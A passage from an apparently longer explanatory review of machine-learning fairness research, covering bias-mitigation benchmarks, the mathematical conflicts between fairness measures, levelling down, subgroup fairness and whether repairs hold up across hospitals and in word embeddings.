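Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, compared 17 methods on eight tasks, such as predicting a person's income, credit risk or likelihood of reoffending. The 17 include only 12 distinct methods, because the researchers ran three of them with two or three settings each. They applied the methods to seven kinds of model, four of them small neural networks, and repeated each combination 50 times with different random splits of the data. Only seven of the 17 adjust the answers of a finished model. The others alter the training data or the training itself, so the owner has to retrain the model.

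The researchers used 11 measures of performance and four of fairness. Three of the fairness measures were the group gap, the equal opportunity difference and the average odds difference, which averages the gaps between groups in the two rates that equalised odds compares. The fourth, the error rate difference, compares how often the model is wrong about each group. In the invented table of 100 men and 100 women, the network is wrong about 14 men and 24 women, so the error rate difference is 10 percentage points.

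Fairness improved significantly in 59% of cases when measured by the group gap, 52% by the equal opportunity difference, 50% by the average odds difference and only 24% by the error rate difference, an average of 46%. Accuracy fell significantly in 66% of cases.

Chen and colleagues also report that fairness and performance both got worse in 25% of cases, but here they counted single runs instead of averages over 50, used no significance test and left out the error rate difference. Because single runs vary by chance, about half the runs of a method that did nothing would still be less accurate than the average original model, and about half would be less fair. If these two kinds of variation were unrelated, about a quarter of the runs would be worse on both counts. The overall 25% is therefore weak evidence of harm.

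Reweighting, which gives some training examples more influence than others, made both fairness and performance worse in 12% of runs. One version of calibrated equalised odds, which changes some of a finished model's answers at random, did so in 68%.

The researchers judged whether a gain in fairness was worth the lost accuracy by comparing each method with a deliberately crude one, which replaces a random share of the model's answers with the most common answer. If it replaces all of them, everyone gets the same answer and the group gap disappears. A useful method should lose less accuracy than this for the same gain in fairness. Reweighting met this standard or improved both fairness and performance in 77% of runs, compared with 13% for the version of calibrated equalised odds tested. The comparison guards against the problem in CARE's test with random neurons, where almost any large disturbance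 narrowed the gap.

### One method, several verdicts

Learning Fair Representations (LFR) rewrites the training data to obscure the protected attribute. Chen and colleagues ranked the 17 methods on each measure and averaged the ranks over all tasks and models.

| Measure | LFR's average rank | Position among the 17 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Group gap | 2 | Best |
| Average odds difference | 2 | Best |
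| Equal opportunity difference | 3 | Best |
| Error rate difference | 15 | Worst |
| Accuracy | 14 | Joint worst |

An extreme case helps explain this pattern. In the census data, 31% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000. A model that predicted "below" for everyone would score a perfect zero on the first three measures, because everyone would get the same prediction. But it would be wrong about all the high earners, so its error rates for men and women would differ by 20 points. LFR caused large drops in performance in 89% of comparisons, which suggests that it moved partway toward this extreme.

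A method can also look good mainly on the measure it was tuned for. Reject option classification changes a finished model's least certain answers, in favour of the group the model usually treats worse and against the other. When Chen and colleagues tuned it to the group gap, it worsened both accuracy and the group gap in only 1.3% of runs, but it worsened both accuracy and the average odds difference in 22.6%. When they tuned it to the average odds difference, it worsened both accuracy and that measure in 17.3% of runs, and both accuracy and the group gap in 32.0%.

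*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later study led by the same researcher, tested eight methods, five of them recent, on four kinds of model, including a neural network. It confirmed that the group gap, the equal opportunity difference and the average odds difference usually rise and fall together, and it cites a 2024 study of image classifiers with the same result. It did not test the error rate difference or repeat the counts behind the 46% and 25%, so the evidence for those figures is still the 2022 benchmark.

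Two of these measures also gave sharply conflicting results in the 2025 study. The researchers built a simple method that gives both groups the same rate of favourable predictions by setting a separate cut-off for one of them, and compared it on 32 tasks with MirrorFair, the most advanced of the eight methods. The simple method was significantly better on 19 tasks and worse on four when measured by the group gap, but better on one and worse on 21 when measured by the equal opportunity difference.

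Papers can use the same name for different measures. The 2022 paper's formula for the average odds difference averages the absolute values of the two differences, while the 2025 paper's formula keeps their signs, so differences in opposite directions can cancel. For the invented table, the first formula gives 15 points and the second gives 5.

The best method also changes with the task. In the 2022 benchmark, Optimized Pre-processing had the best trade-off in 77% of comparisons for predicting reoffending with sex as the protected attribute, but in none for predicting income or credit risk. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) argues that no general ranking can exist, because what counts as bias depends on where the model is used. It also points out that researchers often compare new methods with a small set of older ones, mostly from 2016 to 2019. A method reported to beat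 existing ones may therefore not have been tested against recent ones.

### Why the measures conflict

Some of these conflicts are mathematically unavoidable. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a model usually can't have both equal error rates and equally reliable predictions for two groups. The proof needs four quantities for each group:

- the base rate *p*, the share of people who truly belong to the class being predicted
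- the false negative rate (FNR), the share of those people whom the model misses
- the false positive rate (FPR), the share of everyone else whom the model wrongly puts in the class
- the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of the model's positive predictions that are right

In a group of *N* people, *pN* belong to the class and the model finds *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. If these make up a share PPV of all its positive predictions, the number of wrong ones is *pN*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people outside the class gives

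FPR = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must normally differ.

In the invented table, 40 of the 100 men and 20 of the 100 women earn more than $50,000. Suppose a repair equalises the error rates, so that in each group the network correctly identifies 80% of high earners and wrongly predicts "above" for 10% of everyone else.

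| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High earners predicted "above" | 32 of 40 | 16 of 20 |
| Others predicted "above" | 6 of 60 | 8 of 80 |
| Predictions of "above" that are right | 32 of 38 (84%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |

A prediction of "above" is now much less reliable for a woman than for a man. To make it right 84% of the time for women too, while still finding 16 of the 20 high earners among them, the network could wrongly predict "above" for only three women, because 16 ÷ 19 is 84%. The false positive rates would then be unequal again, at 3.75% (3 in 80) for women and 10% for men.

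Both conditions can still hold if the base rates are equal, or if the network never wrongly predicts "above", which makes the false positive rate zero for everyone. They can also hold if every prediction of "above" is wrong, but that case has no practical use.

As Chouldechova notes, Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for models that give a probability instead of a yes or no. Suppose the probabilities are accurate within each group, so that 30% of the people given a score of 30% belong to the class. The average score in each group then equals its base rate *p*. Suppose also that people in the class have the same average score *x* in both groups, and people outside it have the same average score *y*. Then, for each group,

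*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*

which can be rearranged as

*y* = *p*(1 − *x* + *y*)

If *p* differs between the groups, both equations can hold only if *y* is 0 and *x* is 1, which means the model is certain and right about everybody. The only exceptions are therefore equal base rates and perfect prediction.

These results helped explain a dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. At those rates, equal reliability and equal false negative rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white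 defendants, so both sides' figures could be correct.

Even a perfectly accurate network can have a group gap. If a network classified everyone in the invented table correctly, it would predict "above" for 40% of men and 20% of women, a gap of 20 points. Closing that gap would take at least 20 wrong predictions. The network could wrongly predict "above" for women, "below" for men, or some of each.

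Because fairness measures can conflict, a bias repair can be judged only against a stated measure. The researcher should choose that measure before the test and explain why it suits the model's intended use, because someone who computes four measures afterwards has a good chance of finding one that improved.

### Two ways to close the same gap

The choice of measure still leaves open how the gap closed. Here are two possible repairs of the network in the invented table.

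| | Before | Raise the women's rate | Lower the men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men predicted "above" | 38 of 100 | 38 of 100 | 28 of 100 |
| Women predicted "above" | 28 of 100 | 38 of 100 | 28 of 100 |
| High-earning men found | 32 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 25 of 40 |
| High-earning women found | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Group gap | 10 points | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 81% | 79% | 79% |

The first repair gives favourable answers to ten more women, three of whom deserve them. The second takes favourable answers away from ten men, seven of whom deserved them, and leaves the women's answers unchanged. The two repairs would look identical in a results table that reported only the gap between men and women and the overall accuracy.

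Philosophers and lawyers call the second approach levelling down. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) define it as making one group worse off when this isn't needed to help another. They cite the city of Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools after a court ordered it to desegregate them, and argue that many fairness methods do something similar.

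Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can narrow the gap by flagging more Black patients as high risk in doubtful cases and accepting more false alarms. At some point, flagging more of them would reduce accuracy too much. The developers can still narrow the gap by removing the flag from some white patients, but this leaves more cancers undiagnosed and helps no Black patient.

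A repair can lower the better-off group's outcomes without anyone intending it. Many methods search for the most accurate model that satisfies an equality condition. Changing a low-confidence prediction reduces accuracy only slightly, so the most accurate solution is usually to raise some of these predictions in the worse-off group and lower some in the better-off group. Closing the gap only by raising the worse-off group would mean changing higher-confidence predictions, which would reduce accuracy more.

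Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate that every group must reach, which removes any reward for lowering the better-off group's rate. On the census data, this raised women's rate of favourable predictions to match men's without lowering men's. The method usually reduced overall accuracy more than the standard approach did. Their main demonstrations use the training data, so they do not show that the minimum would hold for new people.

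### Image classifiers that got worse for everyone

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found a more extreme effect when they tested published fairness methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as whether the person is wearing glasses. The protected attribute was sex. The methods narrowed the equal opportunity difference, but on average they lowered accuracy for both men and women. The gap shrank because accuracy fell more for the better-off group.

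Their explanation is that large image classifiers make almost no errors on their training images. Error rates on those images are therefore near zero for both groups, and a method that penalises unequal errors during training has almost nothing to correct. The inequality appears only on new images, where the network generalises better for one group than for the other. A method that uses only the training images can't target that difference. It can still reduce the measured unfairness by making the network worse overall, because a network that guesses at random has an equal opportunity difference of zero.

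Zietlow and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy for the worst-off group instead of relying on the gap between groups. Their own method adds synthetic photographs to the training data. With 10,000 real training images, it raised the worst-off group's accuracy from 85.68% to 85.93%, but the equal opportunity difference grew from 23.18 to 25.00 points. Someone who looked only at the gap would have concluded that the method made the network less fair.

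The two measures sometimes agree. In another test, the researchers divided people into four groups, by sex and by whether they had the attribute being predicted. With 160,000 training images, accuracy for the worst-off group rose from 61.74% to 68.06%, and the equal opportunity difference fell from 21.99 to 12.27 points. Overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

Their explanation covers only measures that a perfect classifier satisfies, so it doesn't apply to the group gap, which can be large even when every prediction is correct. A method that penalises the group gap can therefore still have a gap to reduce in a network with no training errors.

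### Gains and losses on tabular data

The 2025 study looked for levelling down on tabular data, which here means rows of facts about people, like the census records. Chen and colleagues measured the rate of favourable predictions for the privileged group, which the original model usually favours, and for the unprivileged group. Across the 256 combinations of eight methods and 32 tasks, the privileged group's rate fell significantly in 52% and rose in 7%. The unprivileged group's rate rose significantly in 64% and fell in 3%. The true positive rate, the share of people belonging in the favourable class whom the model puts there, followed the same pattern.

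This table gives the average changes, in percentage points, for five of the eight methods. Before any method was applied, the average rates of favourable predictions were 48.9% for the privileged group and 34.8% for the unprivileged group, and the true positive rates were 70.4% and 60.5%.

| Method | Favourable predictions, privileged | Favourable predictions, unprivileged | True positive rate, privileged | True positive rate, unprivileged |
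|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | −4.3 | +3.6 | −5.8 | +5.5 |
| Fair-SMOTE | −2.6 | +4.9 | −3.5 | +8.1 |
| Adversarial debiasing | −2.6 | +0.6 | −4.9 | +4.3 |
| Equalised odds | −2.4 | +4.4 | −4.3 | +2.5 |
| FairMask | −1.5 | +1.4 | −1.4 | +1.5 |

The researchers emphasise how often the changes had a "large" effect size. Depending on the method, the unprivileged group's rate of favourable predictions rose by this much in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and its true positive rate in 21.9% to 87.5%. The privileged group's rate of favourable predictions fell by a large effect size in 31.3% to 62.5% of tasks, and its true positive rate in 25.0% to 62.5%.

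But the effect size they used, Cliff's delta, measures how consistently runs with the method differ from runs without it. An increase counts as large if a run with the method scores higher than a run without it in at least about 71% of pairs, however small the margin. Most of the average changes in the table are under 5 points.

MirrorFair raised the overall rate of favourable predictions by 2.3 points on average, so its gains and losses did not cancel. Chen and colleagues' description of the pattern as zero-sum, meaning that one group's gain is the other's loss, is therefore too strong if taken literally. The researchers also found that larger improvements in fairness went with larger losses for the privileged group. Some of that correlation is arithmetic, because the gap is the difference between the two groups' rates and can shrink only if at least one rate changes.

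### Why the two sets of results differ

Chen and colleagues suggest that the difference from the image results comes from training error. After they applied the fairness methods, their models were still wrong on an average of 9% of the training data. The methods therefore had errors to redistribute during training, and the changes carried over to new data. This fits Zietlow and colleagues' explanation, but neither group varied the training error while keeping everything else the same.

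Zietlow and colleagues focused on each group's accuracy, whereas the tabular study measured favourable predictions and how often they were right or wrong. More favourable predictions can mean more mistakes. Equalised odds raised the unprivileged group's true positive rate by 2.5 points on average, but raised its false positive rate by 5.7 points. Changes of that size would lower the group's accuracy unless at least about 70% of its members belonged in the favourable class.

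The privileged group could lose accuracy at the same time. Its true positive rate fell by 4.3 points and its false positive rate by only 1.1, which would lower its accuracy if more than about 20% of its members belonged in the favourable class. By the standard used for the photographs, equalised odds may have made both groups worse off on some tables too. This is a rough inference from averages over many tasks, and measuring each group's accuracy would show whether it is right.

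Whether the extra false positives harm anyone depends on the decision. Chen and colleagues count them as a benefit, since the person receives a favourable answer. That makes sense for a job interview, but less so for a loan the person can't repay.

The tabular results are also less surprising than the contrast with photographs suggests. Mittelstadt and colleagues had already run two popular fairness toolkits on census and credit data and found that the toolkits raised one group's rate and lowered the other's. The evidence for neural networks in particular is weaker, because the 2025 study's totals combine one neural network with three other kinds of model.

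Chen and colleagues then applied MirrorFair only to the unprivileged group and kept the original predictions for everyone else. Compared with ordinary MirrorFair, this gave the privileged group significantly more favourable predictions in 19 of the 32 tasks and made almost no difference to the unprivileged group. Accuracy was about the same, but the group gap was significantly worse in 16 tasks and better in only one. As in one of Zietlow and colleagues' tests, a change that left one group better off and the other no worse off scored as less fair.

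### When redistribution is the aim

Losses for the better-off group are not always a fault. Suppose a lender has money for 66 loans, and the network in the invented table picks 38 men and 28 women. With the number of loans fixed, the lender can equalise the groups' rates only by lending to 33 of each, so five women gain a loan and five men lose one. This isn't levelling down in Mittelstadt and colleagues' sense, because the men's losses make the women's gains possible.

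They accept that taking from an advantaged group can be justified when a good is scarce or when the advantage was itself unfair. One example is college sport, where few colleges could afford to fund every team as generously as they have funded the most prestigious men's teams. But they object that a classifier usually has no information about how much of a good is available. If a man loses a favourable prediction, nothing in the method ensures that a woman receives one. When cancer screening has enough capacity for everyone, missing one patient's tumour doesn't free up anything another patient needs.

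The opposite problem arises when a repair only raises rates. Applying MirrorFair to the unprivileged group alone increased the overall rate of favourable predictions by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for ordinary MirrorFair. That is one more favourable prediction per 100 people. The extra prediction may require no extra resources if it is that a defendant will not reoffend, but a lender would need the money for another loan.

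Researchers can show these differences by reporting each group's rates before and after the repair, along with the gap. CARE's results table gives only the gap and overall accuracy, so its figures for sex in the income network don't show whether women gained favourable predictions, men lost them, or both groups lost some and men lost more.

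## Subgroups that a fairness score leaves out

Reporting each group's rates shows who gained and who lost from a repair, but a rate for all women is still an average over many kinds of women. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, point out that a classifier can treat the sexes equally and the races equally while favouring only some combinations of the two. In their example, it gives favourable answers only to black men and white women. With 100 people in each combination, the counts are:

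| Favourable answers | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Both races | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The group gap is zero by sex and by race, but the gap between black men and black women is 100 points. If half the people in each combination of sex and race truly belonged in the favourable class, the equal opportunity difference would also be zero for both attributes.

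Real classifiers are less extreme, but Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, reports that models repaired by reweighting, adversarial debiasing or adjusting the model's outputs often pass single-attribute tests but still have substantial gaps between groups defined by more than one attribute.

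Users may not be able to tell from a tool's documentation whether it handles combinations of protected attributes. Defrance and colleagues checked the online documentation of 20 bias-repair methods in five toolkits and found it unclear on this point for 12 of them, including GerryFair, which implements the approach of Kearns and colleagues.

### Weighting a gap by the size of the group

Kearns and colleagues propose checking a long list of subgroups and computing, for each one,

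unfairness = (subgroup's share of the population) × |subgroup's favourable rate − overall favourable rate|

The classifier is fair if, for every subgroup on the list, the subgroup's share of the population multiplied by the gap between its rate and the overall rate is at most γ, a limit the tester chooses. For black women in the table, this product is 0.25 × |0 − 0.5|, or 0.125. It is also the share of the whole population whose answers would have to change to bring the subgroup up to the overall rate, here 50 people out of 400.

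Weighting each group's gap by its share of the population allows large gaps in small groups. If the weighted gap is capped at γ = 0.01, a group with half the population may differ from the overall rate by up to 2 percentage points, a group with 10% by up to 10 points, and a group with 1% by any amount.

Kearns and colleagues justify weighting each gap by the group's share of the population because nobody can measure a rate accurately from a few people. But that share doesn't depend on how many people are tested. In a test of a million people, a 1% minority has 10,000 members, which is enough to measure its rate to within about a point, yet the definition would still give its gap very little weight. A tester who cares about small minorities should therefore also report the unweighted gaps and the number of people used to measure each one.

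The list of subgroups needs limits as well, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group made up of everyone it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only groups that a reasonably simple rule can define from protected attributes.

### Why checking every subgroup is hard

Five yes-or-no attributes divide people into 2⁵, or 32, combinations. A group can also be defined by only some of the attributes, as "older women" is, so each attribute can be yes, no or unspecified. That gives 3⁵, or 243, groups, including the whole population. Most real attributes have more than two values. Two sexes, four races, four age bands, three kinds of insurance and a yes-or-no record of disability make 192 combinations.

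Dividing a sample into more groups leaves fewer people in each. Getting 20 people into each of 32 combinations takes at least 640 people, and many more if some combinations are rare. If 10 of the 20 people in a group receive a favourable answer, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20), or 11 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 28% to 72%. If all 32 groups had a true rate of 50%, the highest and lowest measured rates would still differ by about 46 points on average. A tester who reports the largest gap will therefore find one even when the true rates are equal, as in Lum and colleagues' simulations.

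In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) estimate how large a gap between groups chance alone would produce. They tested 117 chest X-ray models and required at least 20 images per group. To simulate chance, they redrew the test patients at random 1,000 times and recorded how far each group's result moved from its original value. At one hospital, the median AUROC gap between the best and worst race groups was 0.060, of which chance would produce 0.046. None of the 117 gaps was statistically significant.

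That result does not show that the groups were equal, because the test would normally detect only gaps of about 0.08 or more. The detectable gap was 0.066 when the researchers averaged the gaps over the two hospitals that record race, and it rose to 0.143 when they also separated the patients by age and by the angle of the X-ray. Twenty images can also come from far fewer than 20 patients. Across the researchers' wider set of models, accounting for repeated patients roughly doubled the gap in false positive rates that chance would produce.

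Computing time is a separate obstacle. A computer can check 243 groups almost instantly, but 30 yes-or-no attributes give about 200 trillion, so the tester needs a way to find the worst group without checking them all. Kearns and colleagues proved that this is essentially as hard as weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a simple rule that predicts labels a little better than guessing, even if no simple rule predicts them well.

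The auditor can treat the classifier's decisions as labels and try to predict them from protected attributes alone. If belonging to a group helps predict the decision, the classifier treats that group differently. In the table, the rule "unfavourable for black women, favourable for everyone else" correctly predicts the decision for 300 of the 400 people, while guessing would be correct for about 200. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method can always find such a rule, even when the groups are simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes.

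The proof concerns the worst case, but ordinary learning methods often succeed on real data. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search for unfairly treated groups in data on 1,994 US communities, with 18 protected attributes such as racial make-up. They trained classifiers to predict which communities had high crime, and compared false positive rates. The classifiers ranged from one with 21% error and no detected unfairness to one with 12% error and an unfairness of 0.025. Predicting low crime everywhere would have given about 30% error.

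The researchers measured these figures on the same communities they used for training. Even with an unfairness of 0.025, a group whose low-crime communities made up a tenth of all communities could have a false positive rate 25 percentage points from the average. And a search that finds no unfairly treated group may have missed one.

### The same repairs with different groups

Most bias repairs also need a list of groups to work on, and *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) shows that the groups between which the tester found a gap can be the wrong ones. The paper starts from a real case in which a chest X-ray model was more accurate for one sex and balancing the data by sex did not help. Later work found that the model relied on chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, which were not equally common in men and women. On test data balanced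 for these objects, the gap between the sexes disappeared.

The researchers built the same problem into four data sets. Each has a label to predict, a shortcut that usually agrees with the label, and a group attribute that a tester might worry about.

| Data set | Label | Shortcut | Group attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Odd or even | Background colour | Digit colour |
| CheXpert chest X-rays | Fluid around the lung | Pacemaker | Sex |
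| CelebA photographs | Blonde hair | Perceived gender | Smiling |
| Civil Comments, online comments | Toxic | Mentions gender | Mentions religion |

In the training data, the shortcut agrees with the label for 95% of one group and 80% of the other. In the test data, it agrees half the time, so it is useless for predicting the label.

The unrepaired X-ray network was 89.8% accurate on data like its training data and 65.9% accurate on the test data. On the training-like data, its accuracy differed by 11.6 points between the sexes and by 5.8 points between patients with and without a pacemaker. On the test data, the sex gap was 5.2 points and the pacemaker gap was 22.0 points. A tester with only the training-like data would have concluded that sex was the main problem.

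Alloula and colleagues compared four repairs, all of which retrain the network:

- resampling, which draws equally from every group
- group DRO, which gives more weight to whichever group the network currently handles worst
- domain-independent learning, which gives each group its own final layer
- CFair, which pushes the network's internal features to look alike across groups

They tried 15 lists of groups with the first two repairs and 12 with the others. Some lists used one attribute. Others combined several attributes, split groups more finely, contained deliberate labelling errors or were completely random. The table gives average results for resampling and group DRO over the four data sets. The scores always compare the two groups defined by the group attribute, such as men and women, whatever groups the repair used.

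| Groups used in the repair | Accuracy, worse-off group | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 70.5% | 6.4 |
| Group attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| Group attribute and label | 69.9% | 7.4 |
| Shortcut | 69.6% | 7.4 |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 |
| Shortcut and label | 77.9% | 3.2 |
| Shortcut, label and group attribute | 79.2% | 2.0 |

Repairing on the group attribute worked no better than repairing on random groups. Repairing on a list of the shortcut and label halved the gap, even though the list did not include the group attribute. The list still helped when half of its entries were wrong, raising the worse-off group's accuracy to 74.1%.

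The slightly larger gaps in the rows below "No repair" are weak evidence of harm, because the gaps varied by about 4 points between training runs. Overall AUROC on the test data is better evidence. Using the group attribute lowered AUROC in 10 of the 16 combinations of data set and repair, by as much as 0.14 for CFair on the digits. The paper reports no effect in "the remaining 4", which leaves two combinations unexplained. The best lists raised AUROC by more than 0.07, and splitting groups more finely made no significant difference.

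### Why balancing by sex did not help

Suppose the training set has 800 X-rays, 400 from each sex. The presence or absence of a pacemaker matches the diagnosis in 380 X-rays from one sex and 320 from the other. Balancing by sex changes nothing, because the sexes are already balanced. Even if the repair left out one sex, the match would still hold in at least 80% of the remaining X-rays, so the network would still learn the shortcut.

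Grouping patients by pacemaker and diagnosis gives two groups of 350, in which pacemaker and diagnosis agree, and two groups of 50, in which they don't. If all four groups count equally, the pacemaker no longer predicts the diagnosis overall. It still does within each sex, agreeing with the diagnosis 73% of the time in one and 36% in the other, because the small groups contain four times as many patients of one sex as of the other. Grouping by pacemaker, diagnosis and sex removes the correlation within each sex too, which fits the last row of the table.

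The right list of subgroups also depends on the repair. Grouping patients by pacemaker alone does nothing for resampling, because half of them have one and the two groups are already the same size. With domain-independent learning, the same grouping raised AUROC on the X-rays by 0.07. That method trains a separate final layer for each group, so no layer can use the pacemaker to tell its patients apart.

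To test this explanation, the researchers used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how close each list could bring the training data to the test data. The lowest value was 0.527 for lists that did not combine the shortcut with the label, 0.113 for the shortcut and label, and zero for all three features. (These values match the divergence taken in the opposite direction from the paper's formula, but the ranking is the same.) Across the data sets, divergence and performance had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.97. But nearly all the lists fall into two clusters, so the correlation mostly repeats the finding that only lists with the shortcut and label work.

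Alloula and colleagues do not suggest changing the groups on which a repair is scored. If the concern is that a model works less well for women, the score should compare women with men, whichever groups the repair used. But the score also needs test data in which likely shortcuts fail and a breakdown by features other than protected attributes. The search that Kearns and colleagues propose covers only protected attributes, so it would miss pacemakers.

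Scoring groups also matter when researchers use them to choose between versions of a repaired network. Alloula and colleagues tested this with Just Train Twice, which trains a second network with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. On the X-rays, AUROC was 0.740 without repair. Choosing the version by its results on groups defined by shortcut and label gave 0.791, but using all three features gave 0.682, although that grouping was best for the other repairs. Small samples may explain the lower score, since the rarest of the eight groups makes up only 1.25% of the biased data. Choosing by sex alone also gave 0.791, so these results do not clearly favour one grouping.

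The study covers only one kind of bias, which the researchers created themselves. They knew the shortcut and had labels for it, whereas a model's owner who finds a gap in its results between men and women usually has to work out the cause first.

### Whether a closed gap stays closed at another hospital

A hospital often uses a model that someone else developed and tested on different patients. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies fairness in this situation, using 3,456 networks trained on chest X-rays from Boston. The networks covered four diagnostic tasks, four attributes and six training methods, with many settings for each. The paper compares groups by how often the networks missed a disease or, when the task was to recognise a healthy X-ray, how often they called an ill patient healthy.

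For Boston patients, ordinary networks missed an enlarged heart at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between those aged 18–40 and those aged 80 or over. Repairing the networks with group DRO or with DANN, which trains the network to hide which group a patient belongs to, could close this gap while keeping a similar AUROC.

The researchers then tested the networks on X-rays from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a high AUROC in Boston also tended to have a high AUROC elsewhere, but fairness was much less consistent. For fluid around the lung, the gap between age groups in Boston had a correlation of 0.98 with the gap elsewhere. For a collapsed lung, with groups defined by sex and race together, the correlation was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In half of the 16 combinations of task and attribute,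 a small gap in Boston was a poor or misleading guide to the gap elsewhere, since five had a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5.

A gap can open because a move to new patients affects groups differently:

new gap = old gap + (change for women − change for men)

One ordinary network, trained at Stanford to recognise healthy X-rays, misclassified ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate, with a gap (women minus men) of −0.1 percentage points. On Boston patients, the error rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, and the gap became 3.2 points. Bringing the original gap even closer to zero would not have prevented it from widening in Boston.

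Yang and colleagues also asked how a developer with only home data should choose a network. They compared two rules over 42 combinations of outside data set, task and attribute. Choosing the network whose internal features revealed least about a patient's group led to a smaller average gap on the outside data than choosing the one with the smallest home gap. The published p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ greatly overstates the evidence. The test they name can't give a value below about 10⁻²⁴ when comparing 42 results with 42 others, so they probably applied it to their 1,000 resampled averages. Resampling more often would make the p-value smaller without adding any data.

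Lotfinia and colleagues' results suggest one reason why gaps change between hospitals. Each of their models reported a disease when an X-ray scored above a single cut-off used for everyone. The median gap between race groups in false positives was 12 per 100 healthy X-rays at the Boston hospital and 6 at Stanford. The models had no significant race gap in AUROC at either hospital, so the detected differences came from where the cut-off fell within each group's scores. Adjusting the cut-off to close the gap in Boston might therefore not close it at Stanford, although the researchers did not test such a repair.

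Pooling patients from both hospitals produced a gap between races of 21 per 100, larger than the gap at either hospital. All the Hispanic test patients came from Boston and most of the Asian ones from Stanford, so part of the apparent gap between races was a gap between hospitals. A developer who scored a repair on pooled data could mistake a difference between hospitals for a difference between races.

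Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation*, also tested specific repairs at a second hospital. Their networks outline the chambers and muscle of the heart in MRI scans, and are scored by overlap with an expert's outline, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers deliberately trained on scans from 4,221 White people but only 15 Black people, then repaired the bias by showing the network scans from both groups equally often. On other people from the same source, the gap in median scores fell from 0.050 to 0.003, almost entirely because the score for Black people rose.

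At a London hospital, the unrepaired network's gap was only 0.007, and the same repair increased it to 0.012. A second repair first cropped the scans to the heart, because earlier work had traced the bias to areas outside it, and then balanced the groups in the same way. Its gap was larger than the first repair's on the original source, at 0.016, but smaller in London, at 0.008. The London test had only 84 patients and none of the London gaps was statistically significant, so these results don't establish which repair is fairer. The second repair more clearly improved accuracy in London, raising the median score from 0.886 to 0.928 for White patients and from 0.879 to 0.920 for Black patients.

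## Bias that remains after a model passes its test

A gap that a repair has closed can reopen when the model is used on different patients. Bias can also remain in the same model on the same data if the repair removes only the part that the chosen measure detects. Three studies found this kind of remaining bias, one in word embeddings and two in language models.

### Word embeddings after a gender repair

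A word embedding gives each word a vector, a list of numbers based on how people use the word in a large collection of text. Words with similar uses get similar vectors, and the vectors also reflect stereotypes in the text. One embedding completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

The developers of two repairs measured a word's gender bias as

bias of *w* = *w* · (*he* − *she*)

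where each letter or word stands for its vector. The result is zero if the word is equally close to "he" and "she". The first repair, Hard-Debiased, edits a finished embedding to remove the gender direction from every word that has no gender in its meaning, so it scores well almost by construction. The second, GN-GloVe, trains a new embedding that concentrates gender in one number of each vector, which the user can then delete.

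In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) looked for gender in the rest of the vector. They took the 5,000 words with the strongest bias before the repair, half of them closer to "he" and half closer to "she". They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 of these words to predict which half a word came from, and tested it on the other 4,000. They also sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters without using labels, and checked how well the clusters matched gender. Guessing would score about 50% on either test.

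| Repair | Classifier, before | Classifier, after | Clusters, before | Clusters, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-Debiased | 98.25% | 88.88% | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| GN-GloVe | 98.65% | 96.53% | 100% | 85.6% |

For GN-GloVe, "before" means an ordinary embedding trained on the same text. After the first repair, the classifier kept 81% of its advantage over guessing, which is right 50% of the time. After the second, it kept 96%.

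The repairs left so much bias in place because they shifted related words as a group. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", and those neighbours still show its association with women.

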